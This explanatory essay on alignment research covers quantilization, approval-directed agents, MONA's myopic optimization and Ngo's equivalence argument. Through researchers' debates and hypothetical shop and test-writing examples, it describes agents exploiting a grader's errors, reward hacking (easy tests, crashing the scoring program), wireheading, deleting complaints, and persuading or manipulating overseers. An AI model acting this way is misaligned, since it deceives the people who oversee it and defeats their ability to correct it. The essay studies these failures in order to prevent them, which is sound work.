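Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*. Searching still helps, though. If the true ratings also vary, with the same standard deviation of 0.1, then the best of 1,000 predictions averages 0.96, while the true rating of that action averages 0.73. The agent overestimates the rating, but the action is still much better than one picked at random, which would average 0.5. The agent could correct the overestimate by halving the distance between each prediction and 0.5, but this would leave the order of the actions unchanged.

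If we add a disastrous action to the earlier 1,000 that all deserve 0.5, and the predictor mistakenly puts it at 0.95, the agent will almost always choose it. An ordinary action would need a random error of 4.5 standard deviations to beat it, which happens in about three searches out of a thousand. The predictor can be very accurate on average and still produce this result, because one large overestimate of a bad action is enough. Correcting for optimism doesn't help, because the correction relies on knowing how large the errors tend to be, and this error is far larger than the others.

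Training a chatbot against a reward model involves a similar search, because the training favors answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call it *over-optimization* when further training raises the score while the real quality of the answers stagnates or falls. Wen and colleagues' experiment on misleading answers comes close to showing this, though Chandna and colleagues got much better results once both models had the full passages.

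Better prediction doesn't help when the raters are misinformed. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, an agent acting on perfect predictions of the immediate ratings would have given the same bad advice.

### Quantilization

An agent can limit the damage by not always taking the action with the highest predicted rating. If it picks at random from the 100 actions with the highest predicted ratings, out of the 1,001 available, it chooses the disastrous one only 1% of the time.

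Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this idea under the name *quantilization*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action before any optimization, for example how likely a person would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, or here by predicted approval, and draws one at random from the top tenth of the distribution, or another fraction the designer chooses.

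The guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes D(a) for the base probability of an action *a* and *q* for the fraction the agent draws from. Since the agent keeps only a fraction *q* of the total probability, it has to divide the probabilities of the remaining actions by *q* to make them add up to 1. So it takes any action with a probability of at most

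D(a) / q.

In the example every action has a base probability of about 0.1%, and dividing by 0.1 gives 1%. If the base distribution instead describes a careful person who would choose the disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer chooses it at most once in 100,000, however highly the predictor rates it. By the same reasoning, the average harm is at most ten times what the base distribution would cause. With a top fraction of 1%, it is at most a hundred times.

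Quantilizing makes the agent less effective. In the version where true ratings vary, the maximizer's choice has an average true rating of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the quantilizer's and 0.5 for a random action. The limit also applies to each decision separately, so an agent that runs a 1% risk of disaster 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, and also when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

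Carey examined what happens when the score misses part of what the designer wants. Taylor's guarantee holds if the score can overrate actions by any amount but can underrate them only by a limited amount. Without that limit, the people whose behavior forms the base distribution might do well on average only because of a few excellent actions that the score ranks low. The quantilizer would discard those actions and keep harmful ones that the score ranks high.

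Carey then tried quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a car had to get out of a valley, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right, so an agent trained to maximize the score stayed on the right-hand hill and never reached the finish. In another, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the agent could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers, which learned by imitating the highest-scoring human games, did better than the maximizing agents by the true measure in all three games. But only the strictest quantilizer, which imitated the top 1% of human games, clearly beat an agent that imitated all of them, and only in the hopping game. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, including in pinball, the only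 game where the theory offered a guarantee.

The agent can approximate quantilization simply by drawing ten actions from the base distribution and taking the one with the highest predicted rating. It can only choose an action it has drawn, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. It is harder to find a base distribution that is safe and also contains actions worth taking. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

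### Would the failures be mild?

Under Christiano's rule, the agent takes the action with the highest expected rating, with no random draw. He believed that such an agent would still be safe if its predictor were roughly right. In an essay on Arbital about act-based agents, he argues that a very wide range of interpretations of human preferences are good enough to start from. An agent that starts with any of them will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating her, and her answers will gradually lead it to the right interpretation. He thinks a designer would fall outside this range only by getting the model of human wishes, or the framework underneath it, badly wrong.

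According to a comment by Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a predictor might learn a general rule that people take and approve of whichever actions maximize expected utility, but with a notion of utility that isn't quite theirs. If killing the users maximized that utility, it would predict that they approve, and the agent would kill them.

A milder version could happen in the shop. Suppose the owner has only ever rated honest ways of selling things, and she rated the most profitable ones highest. The rule "she approves of whatever raises sales" fits every example. An agent that learned this rule would predict the highest rating for the invented reviews, because they would bring in $9,000.

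Christiano replied that such a prediction is clearly wrong, so the question is how hard it is to notice that it is wrong or at least uncertain. He acknowledged that it might look comically bad to us partly because we are humans predicting other humans, but he still thought it easy to predict that people won't generally endorse actions that leave them dead.

The words "at least uncertain" help his case, because if Hugh's ratings reflect the stakes, as they should on the bridge, even a small chance of disaster is enough to make the agent avoid an action. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies only if the predictor is both confident and wrong. A learned rule that fits all the examples could well produce such confidence, but so far both sides rely on intuition about how predictors generalize.

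In the same discussion, Ryan Carey, who later ran the quantilizer experiments, pointed out that it matters how the agent uses the predictor. He accepted Christiano's claim for an agent that samples from the actions people might take, because most actions near a good one are probably good too. But an agent that optimizes can end up at an extreme action that nobody foresaw, which could easily be catastrophic.

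The example with 1,001 actions supports Carey. The predictor is roughly right about 1,000 of the actions, which puts it well inside Christiano's crater by any ordinary test. But the maximizing agent takes the one action the predictor is badly wrong about. Asking the overseer would not reliably prevent this. Suppose the agent can also stop and ask, and correctly predicts a rating of 0.9 for doing so. That beats all the ordinary actions about 97% of the time, so the agent would usually ask when none of its predictions is badly wrong. It would still choose the disaster, which has a predicted rating of 0.95.

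Christiano's claim is more convincing for harms that are obvious from the action's description. A predictor is unlikely to predict a high rating for "kill the user". It is more likely to overrate an action whose harm depends on the details, and the more options the agent considers, the more such actions there are among them.

### Agents that look for their grader's mistakes

In the cases described so far, the agent comes across the predictor's errors by accident. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that an agent whose aim is to get high grades has a reason to look for them. He was discussing designs in which one part of an AI proposes plans and another, the grader, evaluates them. If the first part aims only for a high grade, a plan that the grader wrongly rates highly meets that aim as well as one that deserves its grade, and is probably easier to find.

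Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. She could make him care about hard work and good behavior, or about doing what she would *evaluate* as hard work and good behavior. Either way, he acts the same at first. But if he cares about her evaluation, he studies how she makes it. He notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher and so rates plans involving the teacher slightly higher. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might find some strange sequence of symbols that makes his model of her return a score of ten million. He would have no use for such discoveries if he cared about hard work and good behavior themselves.

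The agent can look for inputs that would fool the grader without tampering with a real person or machine. The grader can be entirely hypothetical, like Hugh after a few hours of thought. Turner objects to an AI that, once trained, chooses its plans in order to get high grades, not to people grading an AI's behavior while they train it.

He names approval-directed agents among the designs he would give up, though he concedes that they are less exposed than most because they compare single actions, which are far fewer than plans made up of many actions. If the agent chooses among a handful of simple options, he expects the problem to be fairly mild. But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find seriously deceptive ones. The shop assistant would have little to exploit with its four options, but a great deal if it could write the owner any message it liked.

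On Turner's account, a smarter agent finds more ways to get a high rating for a bad action. This contradicts Christiano's claim in *Approval directed agents* that if the agent turns out smarter than its overseer expects, the only problem is that some of its intelligence is wasted, which people can fix by trial and error. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader able to withstand an agent of comparable intelligence.

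Rohin Shah agreed that the risk is real but doubted that Turner's alternative avoids it. Someone still has to instill the right values, and that can go wrong too. The mother might end up with a child who values *challenging* work and signs up for harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Shah also argued that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that this particular agent can't exploit its mistakes. Turner replied that values can be somewhat off and still lead to good results, because the agent isn't searching for their flaws. In the end they disagreed mostly about which approach is harder, and neither had experiments to settle it.

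### Applying the rule to the agent's own thinking

Christiano proposes internal approval-direction to keep an agent from exploiting Hugh's mistakes. Arthur wouldn't start a search that Hugh would disapprove of, and even the calculations Arthur uses to predict Hugh's ratings would need Hugh's approval. Christiano's later essay on Arbital gives the example of a thought process that looks for unknown security holes to get maximal approval. An overseer who could see that thought process would rate it badly.

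An approval-directed agent can't choose every internal operation by predicting approval. To work out whether the overseer would approve of moving a number from one part of memory to another, a computer has to move other numbers around, and each of those moves would need approval as well. Christiano replies that goal-directed agents face the same limit. At the lowest level they follow their program, which the programmer wrote because it seemed likely to serve the goal. An approval-directed agent can likewise run on simple rules of thumb, as long as the process that selects and improves those rules follows the overseer's approval.

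Many people remain unconvinced by approval-directed agents, and *Possibility of act-based agents*, a wiki page by IssaRice, collects their doubts. One critic quoted there points out that maximizing approval still means taking the action with the highest score, so unless someone specifies the mathematics that will replace this step, the agent may be an ordinary maximizer with the usual problems. Another doubt is that a model that predicts a person well may need some machinery for planning and pursuing goals, because people do both. Christiano thought the most important question for further research was of this kind, namely whether anyone can build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behavior inside it.

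The usual training methods adjust a system's internal weights to produce a desired output, so they reward a line of thought for where it leads. To guide how the agent, Arthur, thinks, the overseer, Hugh, would need a way to reward or penalize the thought itself, and he would have to see and understand what Arthur is thinking. The tools for this were missing when Christiano wrote about building such an agent. He suggested building systems out of separate modules, so that people could put extra requirements on the part that reasons about decisions, but he didn't know whether the algorithms that prove useful would allow it.

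There was also no theory of how such an agent would behave as a whole. Christiano expected a series of steps that Hugh approves of to add up to behavior Hugh approves of, provided Hugh is coherent. He said that an agent made of approval-directed parts might make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and he considered this an advantage. Nobody had worked out which properties the parts must have for the whole to be safe, and Christiano was unsure whether a clean answer exists.

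Even with all of this, the agent would need to predict Hugh's ratings of its thoughts, and those predictions would contain errors too. Choosing the best of five possible next steps selects for prediction errors much less than choosing the best of 10,000 finished actions, but an agent that thinks quickly makes such choices billions of times.

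## Optimizing one step at a time: the formulas and the dispute over them

Christiano's agent compares ratings of single actions and gives an action no credit for the ratings that later actions might earn. Developers can build the same limit into training, an approach called *myopic optimization*. Its most developed form is MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) introduced MONA at Google DeepMind and credit Christiano's essay with a similar aim. But Christiano's rule describes how an agent makes each decision, while MONA trains a policy that may make its decisions in some other way.

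MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high total score through undesired steps that work only in combination, such as covering a camera and then cheating in front of it. Looking only one step ahead doesn't prevent *single-step* reward hacking, such as entering phantom sales in the shop's ledger.

### Three objectives

Number the present step 0 and the last step of the episode n. Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) looks for a policy that makes the following sum as large as possible:

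r(s₀, a₀) + E[ γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … + γⁿ r(sₙ, aₙ) ].

Here s₀ is the present state, a₀ is the action the policy chooses in it, and r(s₀, a₀) is the reward for that action. The later states and actions are s₁, a₁ and so on. The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight of later rewards. With γ = 1 they count fully, and with γ = 0.9 a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its size. E is again the expected value, here over the states that the agent's actions might lead to.

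A one-step learner, also called greedy or myopic, maximizes only the first term:

r(s₀, a₀).

This is the same as setting γ to 0. Such a learner is of little use if the reward comes only at the end of a long task, because every earlier action earns nothing. MONA therefore adds a second term:

r(s₀, a₀) + A(s₀, a₀).

A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The approval therefore takes later steps into account, even though the optimization is myopic. The overseer can give a single score that covers both r and A. If r is always zero, the agent is trained on the approval alone, which is much the same quantity that Christiano's agent predicts.

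In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah trace the difference to where an agent's foresight comes from. In ordinary RL, most of it comes from the optimization, which finds early actions that lead to later reward, including by routes no person has thought of. In MONA it all comes from the overseer's score, so training favors an early action only if she expects it to be useful. This works only if she judges the action by how promising it looks, without checking what it led to.

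### A two-step example

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer scores the tests, and the program's score is the share of those tests that it passes. One of the MONA experiments used a task like this, but the figures here are invented.

| Tests the agent writes | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
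| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Even a bad program passes easy tests. Ordinary RL without discounting compares total scores across both steps, so the agent learns to write easy tests. The one-step learner compares only the first-step scores, 0.6 for easy tests and 0.8 for thorough ones, so it writes thorough tests. At the second step it writes the best program it can and scores 0.6. Its total is lower than the ordinary RL agent's, but its program has been tested thoroughly.

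Discounting helps only if it is severe. An ordinary RL agent chooses the easy tests whenever 0.6 + γ is greater than 0.8 + 0.6γ, that is, whenever γ is above 0.5. Developers usually set γ close to 1, because otherwise the agent neglects anything that takes time.

The example depends on the overseer scoring thorough tests higher than easy ones. Nobody wants tests for their own sake, so the first score consists entirely of approval, and without it the one-step learner would have no reason to prefer either kind. In *43*, an interview on his podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, what happens if both kinds get the same score. Lindner answered that training would not push the agent toward easy tests, so it would keep whatever habit it started with, which he expected to be a good one. Filan was less sure, because easy tests are also the shortest to write. They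 agreed that a small difference in favor of thorough tests would be enough, and Lindner expects human judgment to provide it.

### What each agent gains by influencing

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about which quantities each kind of agent could benefit from influencing. They draw the task as a diagram with arrows from each quantity to whatever it affects, and apply a test from *Agent Incentives* (2021). Under this test, an agent can have a *control incentive* on a quantity, meaning that the agent could score higher by controlling that quantity, only if a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action through the quantity to something that counts toward the agent's score.

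In ordinary RL, an action affects the present state, which affects the next state, and so on to the end of the episode. Every state produces a reward, and all the rewards count, so the agent can gain by influencing any state or reward from now on. For a MONA agent, the action affects the present state, which determines the present reward and approval, and only these two count toward the action's score. The agent can therefore gain only by influencing the present state, reward or approval.

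The approval stays on the list because the agent is scored partly on it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to convince a human rater that an action will turn out well. In the shop, the agent could raise its score on Monday by praising Monday's display, but not by putting the owner in a good mood for Tuesday's rating.

According to *Agent Incentives*, the theorem's stronger result is that without a chain of arrows, there is no incentive in any task the diagram describes. A chain shows only that the incentive exists in at least one task with that diagram, so an ordinary RL agent may have no use for some of the quantities on its list. Both results require the diagram to be right. The diagram here has no arrow from later states to the present approval, but an overseer who waits to see how things turn out before giving her rating adds one.

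The theorem also doesn't cover what an agent is trying to do. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an agent's intention, which depends on its reasons for choosing a policy, from a control incentive, which depends on whether the best policies would benefit from controlling something. A MONA agent could try to influence next week's ratings even though its training never rewards this.

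### Ngo's equivalence argument

In 2020, several years before MONA, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo argued that one-step training has no clear safety benefit. He used M(s, a) for the score a one-step learner gets for taking action *a* in state *s*. In MONA's terms, M is the sum of the immediate reward and the approval.

His argument uses a standard tool of RL called the optimal *Q-function*. Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and makes the best possible choices from then on. If the action leads to state s′, then

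Q(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × (the highest Q of any action in s′),

where R is the reward for this step. If chance affects which state comes next, the right-hand side is an average over the possibilities.

Suppose a developer knows the reward R and uses its Q-function as the approval score. A one-step learner then takes the action with the highest Q, which is also what ordinary RL teaches an agent to do. In the example, the overseer would score the easy tests 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 and the thorough ones 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the one-step learner would write easy tests. Farquhar and colleagues prove this equivalence and count it in MONA's favor, since with ideal approval MONA can match the best policy of ordinary RL. But Filan points out that using such a score is just doing ordinary RL.

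Ngo then shows that the reasoning also works in reverse. Take any approval function M at all and define a reward as

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest M of any action in s′).

If we put this R into the equation for Q and replace Q with M, the subtracted term cancels the added one and both sides equal M(s, a), so M satisfies the equation. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, notes that for γ below 1 the equation has exactly one solution, so M must be the optimal Q-function for this reward. *From r to Q* (2024) similarly proves that, for language models, each reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function.

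The two-step example works without discounting too, because it ends after the second step. The rewards then come out as follows.

| Tests | Approval for the tests | Best approval at the second step | New reward for the tests | New reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

An ordinary RL agent trained on the new rewards compares 0.6 with 0.8 and writes thorough tests, as the one-step learner does. The new reward scheme subtracts whatever the agent can get at the second step from the first step's reward, so the agent gains nothing by making the second step easier. Ngo grants that this reward isn't always easy to calculate, such as when the agent has a continuous range of actions and nobody can check them all.

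The mathematics is correct, but a commenter on Ngo's post, apparently Alex Turner, objected that the argument also applies to agents nobody would expect to seek power. Suppose every action gets a random score and the agent takes the action with the highest score. By Ngo's formula, this agent maximizes the long-run total of some reward. The existence of an equivalent reward therefore doesn't show that an approval-trained agent is dangerous. The danger depends on which scores people give, whether they are called approval or reward.

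Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, accepted the equivalence but saw no reason to make the conversion. An approval score already identifies which early action deserves credit. After the conversion, the agent has to infer this again from rewards spread over many steps.

### When the agent can influence its own training

Ngo himself says that the equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence the training setup. Suppose the agent in the example can also write tests that crash the scoring program so that it reports 5.0 at the second step. The overseer finds these tests odd and rates them 0.3. The one-step learner compares 0.3 with 0.8 and writes thorough tests.

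Suppose the developers convert the approval into a reward, as Ngo proposes. They don't know about the crash, so they assume that the best score after the odd tests is an ordinary 0.6. This makes the reward for writing those tests 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. But the agent then collects 5.0, for a total of 4.7, compared with 0.8 for thorough tests, so ordinary RL teaches it to crash the scoring program. To restore the equivalence, the developers would have to subtract 5.0 instead of 0.6, which they could do only if they knew about the crash in advance.

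Ngo accepts that the two kinds of training differ here, but he doubts that the difference matters much. If developers take even basic precautions, an agent is very unlikely to tamper with the training code by accident, so one that does probably meant to. Developers then need to keep the agent from forming such intentions, and he doesn't expect one-step training to help much with that. He calls this part of his argument very speculative. He also finds it less convincing when the agent can manipulate people, because it can begin with slight manipulation, get a slightly higher reward and learn to do more. He still leans toward thinking that a one-step learner good enough to be useful would have the same problem, and gives the example of an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time.

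The equivalence is therefore not a strong objection to MONA, because it applies where the agent can't corrupt its scores, and MONA is for situations where it might. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem is consistent with Ngo's formula. The theorem concerns what an agent could gain by changing later scores, while the formula assumes that the agent can change them only by means the developers have allowed.

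### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

Ngo's main conclusion is that one-step training need not produce an agent that thinks only one step ahead. To choose the action with the highest approval, the agent has to estimate how the overseer would rate each one. If she bases her ratings on long-run consequences, the agent can estimate the ratings better by working out those consequences itself. In the example, it may have to think about which faults in a future program the tests would catch. Ordinary RL and one-step training can both reward this kind of planning.

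Shah agreed with this and said he didn't consider short-sighted thinking a major benefit of one-step training. Ngo objects to the assumption that one-step training produces approval-directed agents, not to the agents themselves. He classes them by how they *think*, since they don't choose actions directly for their long-term consequences, and he suspects that ordinary training could produce them just as well. He also thinks nobody has specified clearly enough what short-sighted thinking would be in an AI system.

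An agent can plan ahead without pursuing a goal of its own, just as a person can work out how a bridge will hold up in thirty years because an employer asked for a report. But the agent could also use this ability for other purposes. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that a MONA-trained agent might have goals that differ from its reward, reason about its situation, and choose an action now that commits its later selves to those goals. Training gives it no incentive to do this, but agents that perform well in other ways might also happen to do it. They call this a reasonable concern and credit it largely to discussions such as Ngo's.

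When Filan raised Ngo's argument, Lindner granted that a policy that plans a multi-step reward hack could be optimal even under one-step training, but he thought training was unlikely to find it. Training changes a model in small steps, each toward behavior that scores a little better, and the preparations for a multi-step hack usually don't score better by themselves. In his view, Ngo's argument starts from a model that already plans ahead and works against its developers. Filan replied that if such preparations are easy to find and the overseer can be fooled about where they lead, small steps might still produce the hack. Lindner had no general answer and said it depended on how likely such cases are.

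Farquhar and colleagues also couldn't prove that shorter horizons are always safer. An agent with a short horizon may still take the steps that prepare for a hack if those steps happen to score well for other reasons. Looking further ahead doesn't always earn more reward, either. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would give these totals. The first agent compares only the first rewards, 1 and −1, and takes the first path. The second agent compares the sums of the first two rewards, −9 and 9, and takes the second path.

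Training can also fail to produce a one-step learner, even with γ set to 0. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested learners with this setting on a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own past self. Defecting earns a higher reward in the present round, but cooperating raises the reward available in the next one. A one-step learner should always defect. Some of the learners did, but some trained with Q-learning, a common RL method, learned to cooperate.

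Some agents also learned to give up present reward for more reward later when their training included an outer loop that runs several learners side by side and, at intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. The inner training used only the present reward, but the outer loop favored this behavior because it kept the learners that had done well over many rounds. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none stayed to collect the later reward its own actions had made possible. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulation of a news recommender. Developers who want the benefits of one-step training therefore have to check every process that selects or adjusts the model, including their own choice of which version to keep.

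### Whether small errors stay small

Shah defended one-step training on different grounds, arguing that small errors in a reward can make catastrophic actions score well, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. Most simple rewards give a capable agent a reason to gain power and resources, since these help with almost any long-term aim. Approval gives it such a reason only if the overseer thinks gaining power is the right thing to do. His example was a boat-racing agent that drove in circles because that earned points, though a person rating its moves would not have approved of them.

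Part of this claim can be made precise. Xu proves that if every reward is off by at most ε, the long-run value of an action can be off by up to ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, that is 1 point. Ordinary RL could therefore underrate the best action and overrate a bad one by 1 point each, and choose an action 2 points worse than the best. A one-step learner whose approval scores are off by at most 0.01 always chooses an action whose correct score is within 0.02 of the best.

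This supports Shah on single actions, but the losses accumulate over a long run. If approval is meant to measure long-run value, losing 0.02 at every step adds up to as much as 2 points with the same discounting, so the worst case is no better than for ordinary RL. However, the one-step learner loses those points gradually, which gives people time to notice.

The calculation also assumes that every error is small, so it doesn't cover a single badly overrated action. Errors can also share a cause. Ngo pointed out that a manipulated overseer may misjudge a whole series of actions because of one flaw in how she forms her judgments. Another commenter, evidently Abram Demski, suggested that one-step training deserves its reputation for safety only where small errors in the score can't grow into large errors in the outcome. By that standard, independent mistakes about separate actions would be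 tolerable, but a mistaken view of human values that affects every rating would not.

Ngo's reply to Shah began with a robot that collects berries. If its reward is the number of berries, it has a reason to acquire power and resources. If an overseer instead approves of each action to the extent that she expects it to lead to more berries, and her expectations are correct, the robot still learns to acquire power and resources, because they lead to more berries. Ngo granted that most possible approval functions are safe, but said this is no advantage if none of the safe ones describe the behavior we want.

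Shah answered that an overseer who saw the robot trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove. Ngo replied that a person who gives rewards could penalize the same behavior. The dispute had by then moved from the formulas to how people judge. Shah thought people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards. Ngo thought people naturally judge by outcomes, and that an overseer training an agent to find new strategies would have to predict each action's outcome and rate the outcome.

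Shah disagreed about how people judge. He thought they act mostly on habits and rules of thumb and weigh consequences only when something is new. He noted that most people reject killing one person to save five with the victim's organs, and he doubted that they decide this by adding up outcomes. He conceded that an overseer less intelligent than the agent would probably have to rate actions by their consequences. But he expected overseers with AI assistance to be more intelligent than the agents they train, which would let them judge in other ways. Ngo had also assumed a more intelligent overseer, and said that the answer depends on how such assistance would work in practice.

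The berry example works as an objection if the overseer rates actions only by how many berries they will bring, because she is then calculating the robot's reward herself and her approval is as dangerous as that reward. It doesn't work if she also objects to theft or seizing power regardless of the yield. Turner added that under approval, a dangerous plan needs many separate ratings to all favor it. Ngo denied that the ratings are separate, since the overseer applies the same test to each action. Both points seem right, and which matters more depends on whether the overseer has reasons to object besides the results she predicts.

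### Approval after the whole run

One-step training relies on the overseer's forecasts, which may be poor, while ordinary RL can work without them. Ngo gives the example of an agent that sends an email. In one-step training, the overseer has to judge immediately how good the email was. In ordinary RL, she can give the email a reward of 0 and reward the agent when a helpful reply arrives, and training then passes some of the credit back to the email.

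Shah suggested a way to get the same information without passing credit back. The developers let the agent finish, show the overseer everything that happened, and have her rate each action separately. Ngo calls this *semi-myopia*. The training algorithm is still one-step, because each action is adjusted only by its own score, but that score reflects what the action led to.

Ngo thought this would reduce the handicap of one-step training and called it an interesting direction to explore. But it gives up much of the protection. Suppose a series of actions misleads the overseer into thinking the final result is wonderful. If she looks back over the whole run, she will rate all of those actions highly, and training will reinforce them, just as ordinary RL would by passing credit back from the final result.

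In the example with the tests, an overseer who sees a program pass every test may decide that the tests were better than they looked, and raise the score for easy tests from 0.6 to 0.9. If she looks at the program and finds that it hardly works, she may lower the score to 0.2. Seeing the result improves her rating if she can tell a good result from a bad one, but makes it worse if the agent has made a bad result look good.

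Shah answered that an overseer who worries about manipulation over N steps should give her ratings before N steps have passed. This limits how much the agent's later actions can influence her, but she needs some idea of how many steps a successful manipulation would take. The less she understands about what the agent can do, the sooner she has to judge and the more she must rely on her own forecast.

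## Manipulating the overseer: what the design prevents and what it leaves open

An agent that seeks high ratings can raise them without doing better work, by tampering with the record of the ratings or by manipulating the person who gives them. Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, calls the first the *easy problem of wireheading* and the second the *hard problem*. He describes approval-direction as a way around the hard problem.

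Suppose the shop owner types a score from 0 to 10 into a file every Friday, and several customers have complained this week. Her assistant could answer the complaints, delete them before she reads them, or write a 10 into the file. The table gives invented scores for these options under three designs.

| What the agent maximizes | Answer the complaints | Delete the complaints | Write a 10 into the file |
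|---|---|---|---|
| The number it expects to end up in the file | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| How satisfied the owner will be on Friday | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| How the owner would rate the action now | 8 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that predicts its reward and tries to maximize it will edit the file. Developers could punish every attempt, but they would have to think of every method in advance, while the agent keeps learning new ones.

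Demski prefers a remedy he credits to Daniel Dewey, in which the agent judges each possible future by the utility function it has now. Suppose that function measures the owner's satisfaction. Writing a 10 in the file wouldn't make her happier, so the agent would gain nothing by it. Nor would it gain by rewriting its utility function, because it would judge that plan by its current function too. But it would delete the complaints, because the owner's satisfaction depends on what she believes.

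An approval-directed agent decides whether to delete customers' complaints by predicting how the business owner, as she is today, would rate doing so. Deleting them would please her later if the trick worked, but she would object to it now, so the agent doesn't delete them.

A commenter, apparently Alex Turner, objected that training an agent with rewards need not produce an agent that pursues reward. Demski agreed that the definition of such an agent doesn't require it to seek control of its rewards. But he worries that training can't discourage an agent from doing so, because an agent that correctly models where its rewards come from will do at least as well as an equally capable agent that doesn't. The commenter replied that an agent might settle on other aims before it learns how its training works.

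### The person and her stand-in

The protection depends on the present owner evaluating the plan, which she can't do in practice. Byrnes, in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, expects a capable AI system to need billions or trillions of these evaluations, for plans expressed in terms no person could read. A learned predictor therefore has to predict her evaluations, and Demski lists trust in that predictor as one of the main problems that approval-direction introduces.

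He illustrates a similar problem with a system that learns from labeled examples what counts as building a bridge. The trainers want it to learn about bridges, but the rule "whatever the trainers labeled as a bridge" fits the examples at least as well. More examples won't help, because every new label fits that rule too. In the shop, the predictor might learn to predict the number recorded as the owner's rating instead of the rating she would give. It would then predict a high rating for an action that corrupted its own record to show a high number.

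Demski suggests asking people to judge the system's hypotheses as well as its behavior, for instance by classifying made-up cases. In an imaginary world where nobody labels anything, a bridge is still a bridge, so a rule that identifies bridges and a rule that predicts what people label as bridges give different answers. But the developers would need a way to explain the system's hypotheses to people, which he considers a large problem in itself.

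An AI can also influence a purely hypothetical overseer. Demski imagines an AI that tries to do what an idealized society would decide after long deliberation. To decide well, the society builds a simulation of the real world that includes a copy of the AI. If the copy can take over the society's deliberations, the AI can control the decision it is supposed to follow. The same could happen to Hugh if he consulted a copy of Arthur during his hours of reflection. Demski tentatively suggests that the AI should ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of what is good.

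### Ratings entered after the fact

When Christiano's agent learns from examples, it predicts the rating Hugh will eventually enter. Christiano acknowledged that this rating depends partly on what the agent does in the meantime.

His claim that the agent wouldn't try to manipulate the entries holds for actions that would improve only later ratings. But an action can also improve its own rating. Suppose the shop assistant deletes the complaints on Monday, and the owner reviews the week on Friday. She finds no complaints and rates Monday's work 0.9. An agent that correctly predicts this entry will delete the complaints, even though it looks only one step ahead.

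The owner can prevent this by rating a description of the action before the assistant carries it out. But her judgment still relies on experience. An overseer often expects an action to turn out well because similar actions did before, according to a comment apparently by Christiano. If the assistant faked last month's results, the owner will be too optimistic about this month's proposals, even if she rates them all in advance.

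### Actions that win their own approval

Rating actions in advance also fails if the description persuades the overseer. A commenter on Christiano's first essay imagined a computer powerful enough to simulate Hugh, the overseer, reading about and rating every sequence of actions that Arthur, the agent, could take. Its search would find a sequence whose description brainwashes Hugh. The reply was that this happens only if Hugh rates whole sequences, and that the harm comes from describing the actions to him rather than from carrying them out.

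But even a single action can be a persuasive message, as Turner warned. The assistant could propose to the owner that they post invented reviews, arguing that every shop does it and customers don't mind. If the argument convinces her, she will rate the proposal highly without the assistant having done any preparation. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation of MONA because they consider single-step reward hacking easier to address than the multi-step kind.

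### A novel written one paragraph at a time

Richard Ngo argued that an overseer can be swayed by manipulation that an agent has planned but not yet carried out. In his example, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and a supervisor rates each paragraph immediately. The agent plans a book that would sell well but also contains propaganda in favor of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to work out how the book will continue. As she reconstructs the propaganda, it begins to persuade her, and she rates the paragraph slightly higher. Training then reinforces the kind of planning that produced the paragraph.

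The overseer could predict only that the book will contain propaganda, without imagining what it says. Ngo replies that she then can't tell whether the propaganda helps make the book a bestseller. If her forecast is too vague to persuade her, it is also too vague for her to reward other plans that depend on such details. When the agent is building a rocket, for example, she has to know which nuts and bolts it will need months later. A vague forecast could filter out manipulation if manipulation depended more on exact details than useful work does, but Ngo thinks the opposite is more likely, because engineering usually depends more on details than persuasion does.

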